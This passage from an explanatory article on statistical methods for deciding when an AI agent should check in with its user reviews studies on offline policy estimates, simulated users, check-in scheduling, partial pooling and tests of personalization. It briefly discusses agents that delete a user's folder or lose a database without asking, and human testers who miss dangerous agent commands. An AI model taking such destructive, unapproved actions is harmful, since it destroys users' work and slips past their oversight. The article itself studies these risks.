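| Science experiments | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Household tasks, first agent | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Household tasks, second agent | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Online shopping | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

A company couldn't use these figures to decide whether a policy is good enough to ship. They also understate how much policies differ. The first household agent actually scored 15 percentage points higher than random actions, but the estimates differ by about 1 point. Training repeated successful tasks five times, and each simulated task's score was the highest reward predicted at any step. Both choices may have inflated the estimates.

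The results were also unstable. In one household setting, five runs with different random numbers gave rank correlations from −0.50 to 1.00. A world model's fit to held-out data didn't consistently predict the accuracy of its estimates, so an analyst couldn't pick a reliable model from the log alone.

The model also steers its predictions toward observations that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. This is doubtful in theory, because a website's response to a click shouldn't depend on which agent will click next. The paper's proof that the underlying formula reproduces the new agent's behavior contains an error. In a one-step task where the old agent asks with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5, the formula gives 0.9 instead of 0.5. Steering did help in practice, since removing it lowered the correlation for online shopping from 0.90 to 0.30.

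### A model of when to check in

An analyst can also write a simple user model by hand. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern. People checked whether the result was right, searched from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

Their model calculates the expected time for each possible schedule of check-ins. If the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next check-in comes after step $j$, the expected remaining time is

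$$T(i,j) = c_j + P_{ij}\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\Big(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + T^*(m-1)\Big).$$

Here $c_j$ is the time to confirm the result at step $j$, $d_k$ the time to inspect step $k$ for errors, $f_m$ the time to explain the correction, and $r_k$ the agent's time to redo step $k$. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all steps since the last check-in are right, $F_{im}$ is the probability that step $m$ is the first wrong one, and $T^*$ is the expected time under the best schedule from that point on. Working backward from the last step gives the best place for each check-in.

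Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with random ones in a simulation, with 5,000 runs for each check-in frequency. Repairs were long when check-ins were very rare, and the check-ins themselves took too much time when they were very frequent. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. But the simulation used the same timings and assumptions about users as the model, so it could test whether the calculation finds good schedules but not whether people behave as assumed.

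In the test with people, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's check-ins, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate check-ins.

The model predicted that intermediate check-ins would save time, and they did in all three kinds of task. The paper doesn't compare predicted seconds with measured ones, so we don't know how accurately the model predicted the size of the saving. The prediction was also not fully independent of the test, because the researchers updated the model's timings after every 5 to 10 participants.

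The results by error location fit the model. Extra check-ins cut task time by about 29% when errors came early and about 2% when they came in the middle, but made tasks 4.5% slower when errors came late. Suppose, for illustration, that a 12-step task has check-ins after steps 4, 8 and 12. After an error at step 2, the agent has to redo 3 steps instead of the 11 it would redo with a single check-in at the end. After an error at step 11, it has to redo 2 steps under either schedule, so the earlier check-ins bring little benefit.

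However, the measured saving is larger than the model's assumptions imply for ordinary use, because every task in the main comparison contained an error. At the assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of tasks would contain none. If the extra check-ins take 20 seconds in a task without errors (an invented figure), the average saving falls from 36 seconds to about 17. More reliable agents would reduce it further. At 99% accuracy per step, the model's best schedule for a 16-step task is a single check-in at the end.

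The model also assumes that people recognize an error when they check. In the sessions with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. The 15-minute sessions were too short to show whether people would keep reading carefully for weeks.

### Measuring agreement with experts instead

Another way to avoid simulating the user is to score each decision separately against what a human expert did. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for an Alibaba assistant that asks about symptoms before recommending over-the-counter medicines. Its method, Learn-to-Ask, trains a language model on recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, another model reads the rest of the real conversation and lists what the pharmacist went on to find out. A question scores 1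 if it precisely targets something on the list, 0.5 if it is only relevant and 0 otherwise. The assistant also has to stop asking when the list is empty.

Wei and colleagues used these scores because they had no faithful simulator of patients. The offline figures below come from testing the larger of two models on 400 conversations. The live figures come from a four-week test of a model of the same size that was trained on over 100 times as much data.

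| What was measured | Offline, before training | Offline, after training | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 0.50 average score | 0.64 average score | 88% good questions |
| When to stop | 52% correct | 88% correct | 93% complete information |

The live results are much weaker evidence that the offline scores predict success than the "powerful evidence" Wei and colleagues call them. The live measures are only analogous to the offline ones, and the paper doesn't give the scores of the control group, which used the previous model. It does report that the rate of purchases after a conversation was 1.87 times the historical rate, but the historical data come from a service staffed by people. The deployment shows that a model trained this way can work well in a real product. To show that offline scores predict live ones, the company would have to release several versions and check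 whether those with higher offline scores also did better live.

The offline ranking may be misleading. On the small dataset, the smaller model was slightly better than the larger one at both asking and stopping, but on production data the larger model was clearly better. Scoring agreement with experts also penalizes useful questions that the expert didn't ask. For example, an assistant could get no credit for asking about allergies if the pharmacist forgot to.

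### How do simulated users differ from people?

Language models can play the user and answer whatever the agent asks under a new policy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often than they did with people, and simulated users rated them too highly. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

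For check-ins, these differences could bias an estimate in either direction. As an invented example, suppose a question takes 2 minutes and saves 5 if the user gives a usable answer. If simulated users do so 95% of the time and real ones 60%, the estimated net saving would be 2.75 minutes per question instead of 1. But if the company measures satisfaction, simulated users who are too forgiving would make a policy that acts without asking look better than it is. Simulated users who read every permission prompt would also lead to an overestimate of how many dangerous commands people catch.

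*Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that changing only the model behind the simulated user could change the agent's measured success rate. For participants in the United States, success rates with simulated and human users differed by an average of about 15 percentage points across groups of tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes an attempt to make simulated users more realistic by training them on real conversations. Assistants did substantially worse with these users, which suggests that tests with earlier simulated users had missed some of the assistants' weaknesses.

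Building each simulated user from a real one is a more promising approach for logged sessions. Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and the evaluation company Arena extract a profile from a recorded session, with the user's goal, constraints, preferences and reasons for stopping. The simulated user starts with the original request and files, then responds to what the new agent does. This prevents mismatched replies, but the profile can reflect how the old agent affected the user. If a user was irritable because the old agent kept interrupting, the simulated user may be irritable with every agent.

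Detecting bad simulators is also hard. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal or making the user accept broken work. Three existing sets of checks detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores even favored the users who accepted broken work. That fault would be especially damaging in a study of check-ins, which needs to measure whether users approve bad actions. A new set of checks detected all ten, but the same researchers designed both the faults and the checks. They also tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, and no simulator was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching users' overall behavior and preserving individual users' goals.

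### A simulator checked after launch

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) compares a simulation with what happened after launch, which is rarely possible. The researchers simulated new users of YouTube Music, whom the app asks to pick artists they like. As with check-ins, the questions take time and people can stop answering. The researchers trained the simulator on sessions under the old policy and inferred people's real tastes from what they listened to later. They then ran a new policy that favored artists the user was likely to select. The table shows changes relative to the old policy, with 95% intervals.

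| Source | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation matched the launch results more closely than the live experiment did. The result for artists shown is stronger evidence than the number selected, because a forecast of no change would also have fitted the latter. But the simulation's narrow intervals reflect only chance and the number of simulated users. They leave out any error in the simulator itself, which simulating more users would not remove.

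In another test, the simulator put three policies in the same order as the data from a large live test. Three smaller portions of those data each gave a different order, and only one matched the full data. The simulator's match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random order would match one time in six, and the launch results for the top two policies were +0.75% and +0.79%, with margins of error of more than a percentage point.

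Hsu and colleagues attribute their success to varied training data and to new policies that were not radically different from the old ones. At each step, their simulated users decided only whether to select an artist and whether to continue. A simulator of an agent's users would have to write free-form instructions and react to finished work, and a large cut in check-ins might be a more radical change than the ones Hsu and colleagues made.

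### How to check an offline estimate

A company can test any offline estimate, whether it comes from weights, a world model, simulated users or human judgments about what would have happened, by treating it as a forecast:

1. Before release, record the exact policy, users, outcome and period, along with the predicted difference from the current policy and its uncertainty. It also helps to predict the number of questions, the approval rate and the time per question, because a correct total can conceal errors that cancel out.
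2. Give the new policy to a small random group of users and keep a similar group on the old policy over the same weeks. Always ask before actions that would be unacceptable without approval.
3. Compare the live difference with the recorded forecast, and keep the result whether or not the forecast was right.

If the two estimates come from separate data, the gap between them in standard errors is

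$$z = \frac{\hat\Delta_{\text{offline}} - \hat\Delta_{\text{live}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{offline}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{live}}^2}}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the forecast is a saving of 1.5 minutes per user per day, with a standard error of 0.4, and the saving measured in the live test is 0.4 minutes, with a standard error of 0.3. Then $z = 2.2$, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the forecast was probably too optimistic. If individual users' results have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a live test needs about 2,200 users in each group to reach that standard error of 0.3. A smaller test might not contradict the forecast, but only because its interval is wide. The YouTube Music experiment's interval for artists selected would have been consistent with a 5% fall or a 3% rise.

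The company should also release a policy or two that the offline method ranked lower. Part of the high estimate for the best of 1,000 candidates is probably luck, so testing only that policy makes the method look too optimistic and doesn't test its ranking. Hsu and colleagues included a policy in their live test that had looked roughly neutral in the simulator. After several releases, the company can use the typical size of its past errors to widen the intervals on new forecasts.

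A small release can't check forecasts of rare disasters. If a policy leads the agent to lose a database once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 2,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no such loss.

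## Can the estimate be made for a single user?

A user choosing how often their agent should ask cares mostly about their own results, and the simplest way to estimate those is to use only that user's records. Suppose a gate chose at random between asking and acting at 200 of one user's decision points, with probability one half each time. The outcome is whether the step went well. If that happens about half the time, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the standard error of the difference between asking and acting is

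$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{100} + \frac{0.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.071.$$

The 95% interval is therefore about ±0.14. If the records suggest that asking raises this user's success rate by 5 percentage points, the true effect could be anything from a 9-point fall to a 19-point rise. (The figures in this example and its later variations are invented.)

If the agent took one of the two actions only 10% of the time, the log contains 20 records of it, and the interval grows to ±0.23. An interval of ±0.05 requires about 1,540 decisions, split evenly between the two actions. At 20 eligible decisions per working day, collecting them takes about 15 weeks, and by then the user's habits and the agent's model may have changed.

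A single average isn't enough to design a policy either. If the 200 decisions are split equally among four kinds of command, the interval for each kind is ±0.28. Estimating rare outcomes takes even more data. In the earlier example of a trial before file edits, detecting a drop in undone edits from 6% to 4% took 3,700 edits, and each user contributed only 40.

### Borrowing from other users

An analyst can make up for scarce data by using other people's records. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in systems that learn from people, describes the trade-off. Pooling everyone's data reduces noise, but it risks biasing decisions toward what suits the average person. Partial pooling is a compromise that combines the user's own estimate $\hat d_i$ with the average over all users, $\bar d$:

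$$\hat\theta_i = w\,\hat d_i + (1-w)\,\bar d, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across users, and $s^2$ is the sampling variance of one user's estimate. With 200 evenly split decisions, $s^2$ is 0.005. If $\tau$ is 0.05, then $w = 0.0025/0.0075$, so the user's own data get one third of the weight. Suppose asking helps by 0.04 on average across users, but the estimate from this user's data alone is −0.11. The combined estimate is then −0.01.

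If the true effects follow a bell curve, the 95% range around the combined estimate is ±0.08. Without any data from this user, the range around the population average would have been ±0.10, so the user's 200 decisions narrowed it only a little. In this example, the population average is a better guide than the user's own records. Its typical error is 0.05, compared with 0.071 for the estimate from the user's records alone and 0.041 for the combined estimate.

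The analyst also has to estimate how much users really differ. In the example, the individual estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.087, but most of that variance is noise. Even if asking had the same effect on everyone, the estimates would still have a standard deviation of 0.071.

Partial pooling can misrepresent a minority of users. Suppose asking helps 80% of users by 0.065 and hurts the other 20% by 0.06. The average effect is again 0.04 and the standard deviation is again 0.05, so the analyst would use the same weights. For the minority, the combined estimate would average about +0.007, wrongly suggesting that asking helps them slightly. If the log records something that identifies these users, such as the kind of project they work on, the analyst can pool within groups instead. But each group then has less data, and a user can be unusual within a group too.

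### The health-coach study

Ozolcer and Bae's health-coach study, which had 280 rated turns from seven students, also reports results for groups of users. It evaluates when the agent should use tools, such as web search or running code, not when it should check in. The study's estimated propensities for tool use differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average.

They compared four policies. One never used a tool, one always did, a third followed simple rules for when to use one, and the fourth adjusted those rules for the user's health literacy. Satisfaction is on a standardized scale, and the objective score adds tool success to a measure of engagement.

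| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use tools | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

The weights help explain why always using tools has the highest combined score but does worse than never using them on both components. The objective score counts tool success and engagement equally, but the combined score's weights depend on the user's health literacy. For users with high literacy, the weights are 0.5 for tool success, 0.3 for satisfaction and 0.2 for engagement. For users with low literacy, they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

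A successful tool call scores +1, a failed one −1 and no call 0. If tools kept succeeding about 81% of the time, as they did in the log, always using them would gain about 0.62 on tool success. Engagement would then have to be about 0.72 lower to produce the objective scores in the table. With the high-literacy weights, the net gain would be $0.5 \times 0.62 - 0.2 \times 0.72 \approx 0.17$, even though the unweighted sum falls. This could explain the direction of the reversal but not its full size, since the combined scores differ by 0.26. Ozolcer and Bae note that the columns use different scales and estimators, so they don't add up.

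The next table shows how much better or worse constant tool use scored than no tool use in each group.

| Health literacy | Confidence in own abilities | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

These differences are hard to reconcile with the overall results. Across all users, constant tool use lowered the objective score by 0.10 and satisfaction by 0.03. The last group would have to supply more than half of the data to produce the 0.10 drop, but satisfaction would then fall by at least 0.97. Estimating each group separately from so little data may have caused the mismatch.

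Ozolcer and Bae recommend always reporting results by group, but seven people are too few to show which groups a policy harms. Even if the seven were a random sample and a policy had helped all of them, it could still harm up to about 35% of similar users (a one-sided 95% limit). The intervals in the first table come from resampling sessions, not people, so they don't fully reflect how much the results might differ with another seven students.

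### Picking the best policy for each user

Suppose a company estimates how asking questions affects each user, then turns questions off for those who seem to do better without them. Some of these users do benefit, but others were just lucky on the steps where the agent acted without asking. If the company measures the gain on the same records, it counts that luck as a benefit. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes this problem, known as the winner's curse, for policies that choose treatments based on people's characteristics.

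The table continues the example with 200 decisions per user, an average effect of 0.04 and true effects that follow a bell curve. Gains are relative to always asking, in percentage points of the success rate.

| How the company picks each user's setting | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's own records | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| From the partially pooled estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| From perfect knowledge of each user | 0.6 | 0.6 |

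Using each user's own records to decide whether to ask them works worse than asking everyone, although it looks like the best policy. Even knowing exactly which users benefit from being asked would add little here, because most users do.

*Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2020) found a similar pattern in real data. A software company randomly gave 337,724 new users a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. The researchers trained several models to pick a trial length for each user from characteristics such as skill level and job. They used importance weighting to estimate how much each model's policy would increase subscriptions compared with giving everyone 30 days.

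| Policy | Gain on training data | Gain on held-out users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days for everyone | 4.34% | 5.59% |
| Random forest | 18.67% | 1.32% |
| Linear regression | 8.21% | 4.83% |
| Boosted trees | 8.98% | 6.17% |
| Lasso | 7.97% | 6.81% |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, looked more than four times as good as the 7-day policy in training but did much worse on held-out users because it had picked up accidental patterns. For example, it assigned 30 days to 29% of the held-out users, but in that group, people who had actually received 7 or 14 days subscribed more often. The random forest was better at predicting who would subscribe than lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, so a model can predict outcomes well and still be poor at choosing between actions.

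Lasso's policy did best on held-out users, with an estimated subscription rate of 15.62%, compared with 15.44% for giving everyone 7 days. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues report this difference as highly significant. However, their published subscription rates imply a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points even if all 337,724 users had been in the held-out group, so the difference could easily be chance. Personalization may have done no better than the best single policy, even though the study had far more users than most companies could enroll in a trial of check-ins.

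Holding out data corrects the estimate, but Bastani and colleagues point out that doing so doesn't improve a bad policy. For a single user, splitting the data also leaves less for choosing a setting and less for evaluating it. If we use half of 200 decisions to choose the setting, the estimate from the other 100 has an interval of ±0.20.

Bastani and colleagues instead choose a policy by balancing its expected gain against the chance that the later test will confirm a gain. The policy most likely to pass the test stays close to the logged one. For check-ins, that might mean lowering the agent's probability of asking a user from 0.5 to 0.3 instead of turning questions off.

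### Is the personalization real?

Users can differ without needing different policies. If asking helps novices by 10 percentage points and experts by 2, the agent should still ask both. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, therefore test whether the best personalized policy beats the best single action $a$ for everyone:

$$\psi = \max_{\pi} V(\pi) - \max_a V(a) > 0.$$

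The method divides the data into several parts. It uses some to learn a personalized policy and the best single action, others to fit models of outcomes and propensities, and another to estimate the difference between the policy and that action with a doubly robust formula. The parts then swap roles. The method repeats the whole process with many random divisions of the data and combines the results.

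Repeating the division matters because a single division can mislead. In data on 199,517 participants in online courses, Li and Brunskill estimated that personalizing short motivational exercises would raise completion by 0.18 percentage points, with an interval of ±0.26. Two simpler methods that divide the data only once found a significant benefit in 5% and 11% of random divisions. An analyst who tried a few divisions and reported only the best could easily claim a benefit that isn't there. The new test did find a clear benefit of 0.134 points for joke recommendations, on a scale with a maximum of 5.

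To use this test for check-ins, an analyst should keep all of a user's records in the same part, since one person's decisions aren't independent. A negative result would apply only to the kinds of policy the analyst tried. The guarantee against false positives assumes that one action is best on average, so it doesn't cover a case where asking and acting are equally good overall because benefits to some users cancel harm to others, which is when personalization could help most.

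A different test applies when an algorithm learns separately for each user. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a later HeartSteps trial, in which an algorithm decided up to five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. For 18 of 63 users, the algorithm either consistently forecast that suggestions helped or consistently forecast that they didn't. They then simulated the trial 500 times as if suggestions had no effect on any user, rerunning the algorithm each time. About 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so the original count could be due to chance.

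The results for individual users were more encouraging. The algorithm had estimated that suggestions helped 17 of the 18 users, and no simulated trial had that many such users. Thirteen of the 18 had patterns that rarely appeared in their own simulations. But these results don't show that users needed different policies, because if suggestions help nearly everyone, a fixed policy of sending them would do as well.

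The team had also expected the best action to depend on how much a person used the app. Only four users showed this pattern, fewer than in the simulations. A company could run the same check on an agent that learns when to ask. It would simulate users for whom asking makes no difference and count how many still appear to have a personal policy.

### New users

For a new user, the estimate is the average for other users, or for users with similar recorded characteristics. The user's own data gain influence slowly. In the partial pooling example, they get 5% of the weight after 20 evenly split decisions and half after 400. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* warns that new users often differ from earlier ones, so the starting average may be wrong for them as a group.

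HeartSteps started each user with assumptions drawn from a pilot study. For the first week, it sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 while the algorithm only learned. After that, the algorithm set the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent could set its probability of checking in the same way at low-risk steps.

Ozolcer and Bae tried to speed up this process in a simulation by rewarding the coach for learning about the user in the first two turns. The share of goals achieved rose from 93.5% to as much as 97%. But the reported accuracy in identifying a user's type, out of four, never exceeded 7.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it isn't clear that the coach did better because it knew its users.

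### When one learner uses everyone's data

A system that learns from all users together can serve new users sooner, but the users' records are no longer independent. If the first few users happen to have bad results when the agent acts without asking, the system will ask everyone more often. An analyst who treats a thousand users as independent cases will therefore be too confident in the estimate.

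*Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) measures this error in simulations with 50 decisions per user. In the worst case, the algorithm reacted sharply to small differences and the analysis ignored strong lasting effects of earlier treatments. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value 55% of the time with 50 users and 46% with 500. In the mildest case, they contained it more than 93% of the time. The paper's corrected formula adds the uncertainty from the learned policy itself, which raised the worst-case rates to 91% with 50 users and 95% with 500.

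That correction assumes that the learned policy would settle on the same rule in any sufficiently large trial. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that common learning algorithms can violate this assumption. Suppose asking and acting work equally well at first, but frequent questions tire users. Early luck could lead the system to ask often in one trial, where an extra question would then hurt, and rarely in an identical trial, where an extra question would help. The two trials would still disagree if each had more users. If the company uses the result of either trial as the average in partial pooling, the error carries over to every user's estimate.

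### Would asking have saved this folder?

A log alone generally can't show whether a check-in would have saved a lost folder, but Parbhoo and colleagues explain that adding experimental data can answer a related question about averages. For the steps where the agent acted, the average result if it had asked instead is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid A = 0] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = 1]\,P(A = 1)}{P(A = 0)}.$$

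The log contains every term on the right except $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]$, the average result of always asking, which a randomized trial can estimate. In an invented example, the agent asked on 60% of steps, and 70% of those went well. In a trial where the agent always asked, 76% of steps went well. On the steps where the agent originally acted without asking, asking would therefore have succeeded $(0.76 - 0.7 \times 0.6)/0.4 = 85\%$ of the time. If 80% of those steps actually went well, asking would have raised their success rate by 5 percentage points.

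Averages can narrow down what would have happened in a single episode, such as Tuesday's failure in the earlier example, but they can't settle it. Of 100 steps where the agent acted without asking, 20 failed, and 15 of the 100 would have failed if it had asked. Asking would therefore have prevented at least 5 of the 20 failures. It could have prevented all 20 if it had also caused 15 failures among the steps that went well. If we assume that asking never turns a success into a failure, it would have prevented exactly 5. The chance that asking would have saved a typical lost folder is then 25%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

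More detail about the episode can narrow this range. An engineer could restore the project to its earlier state and confirm that the folder would have survived if the agent had stopped. But the user now knows that they needed the folder, so asking them again won't show whether they would have approved the deletion at the time.
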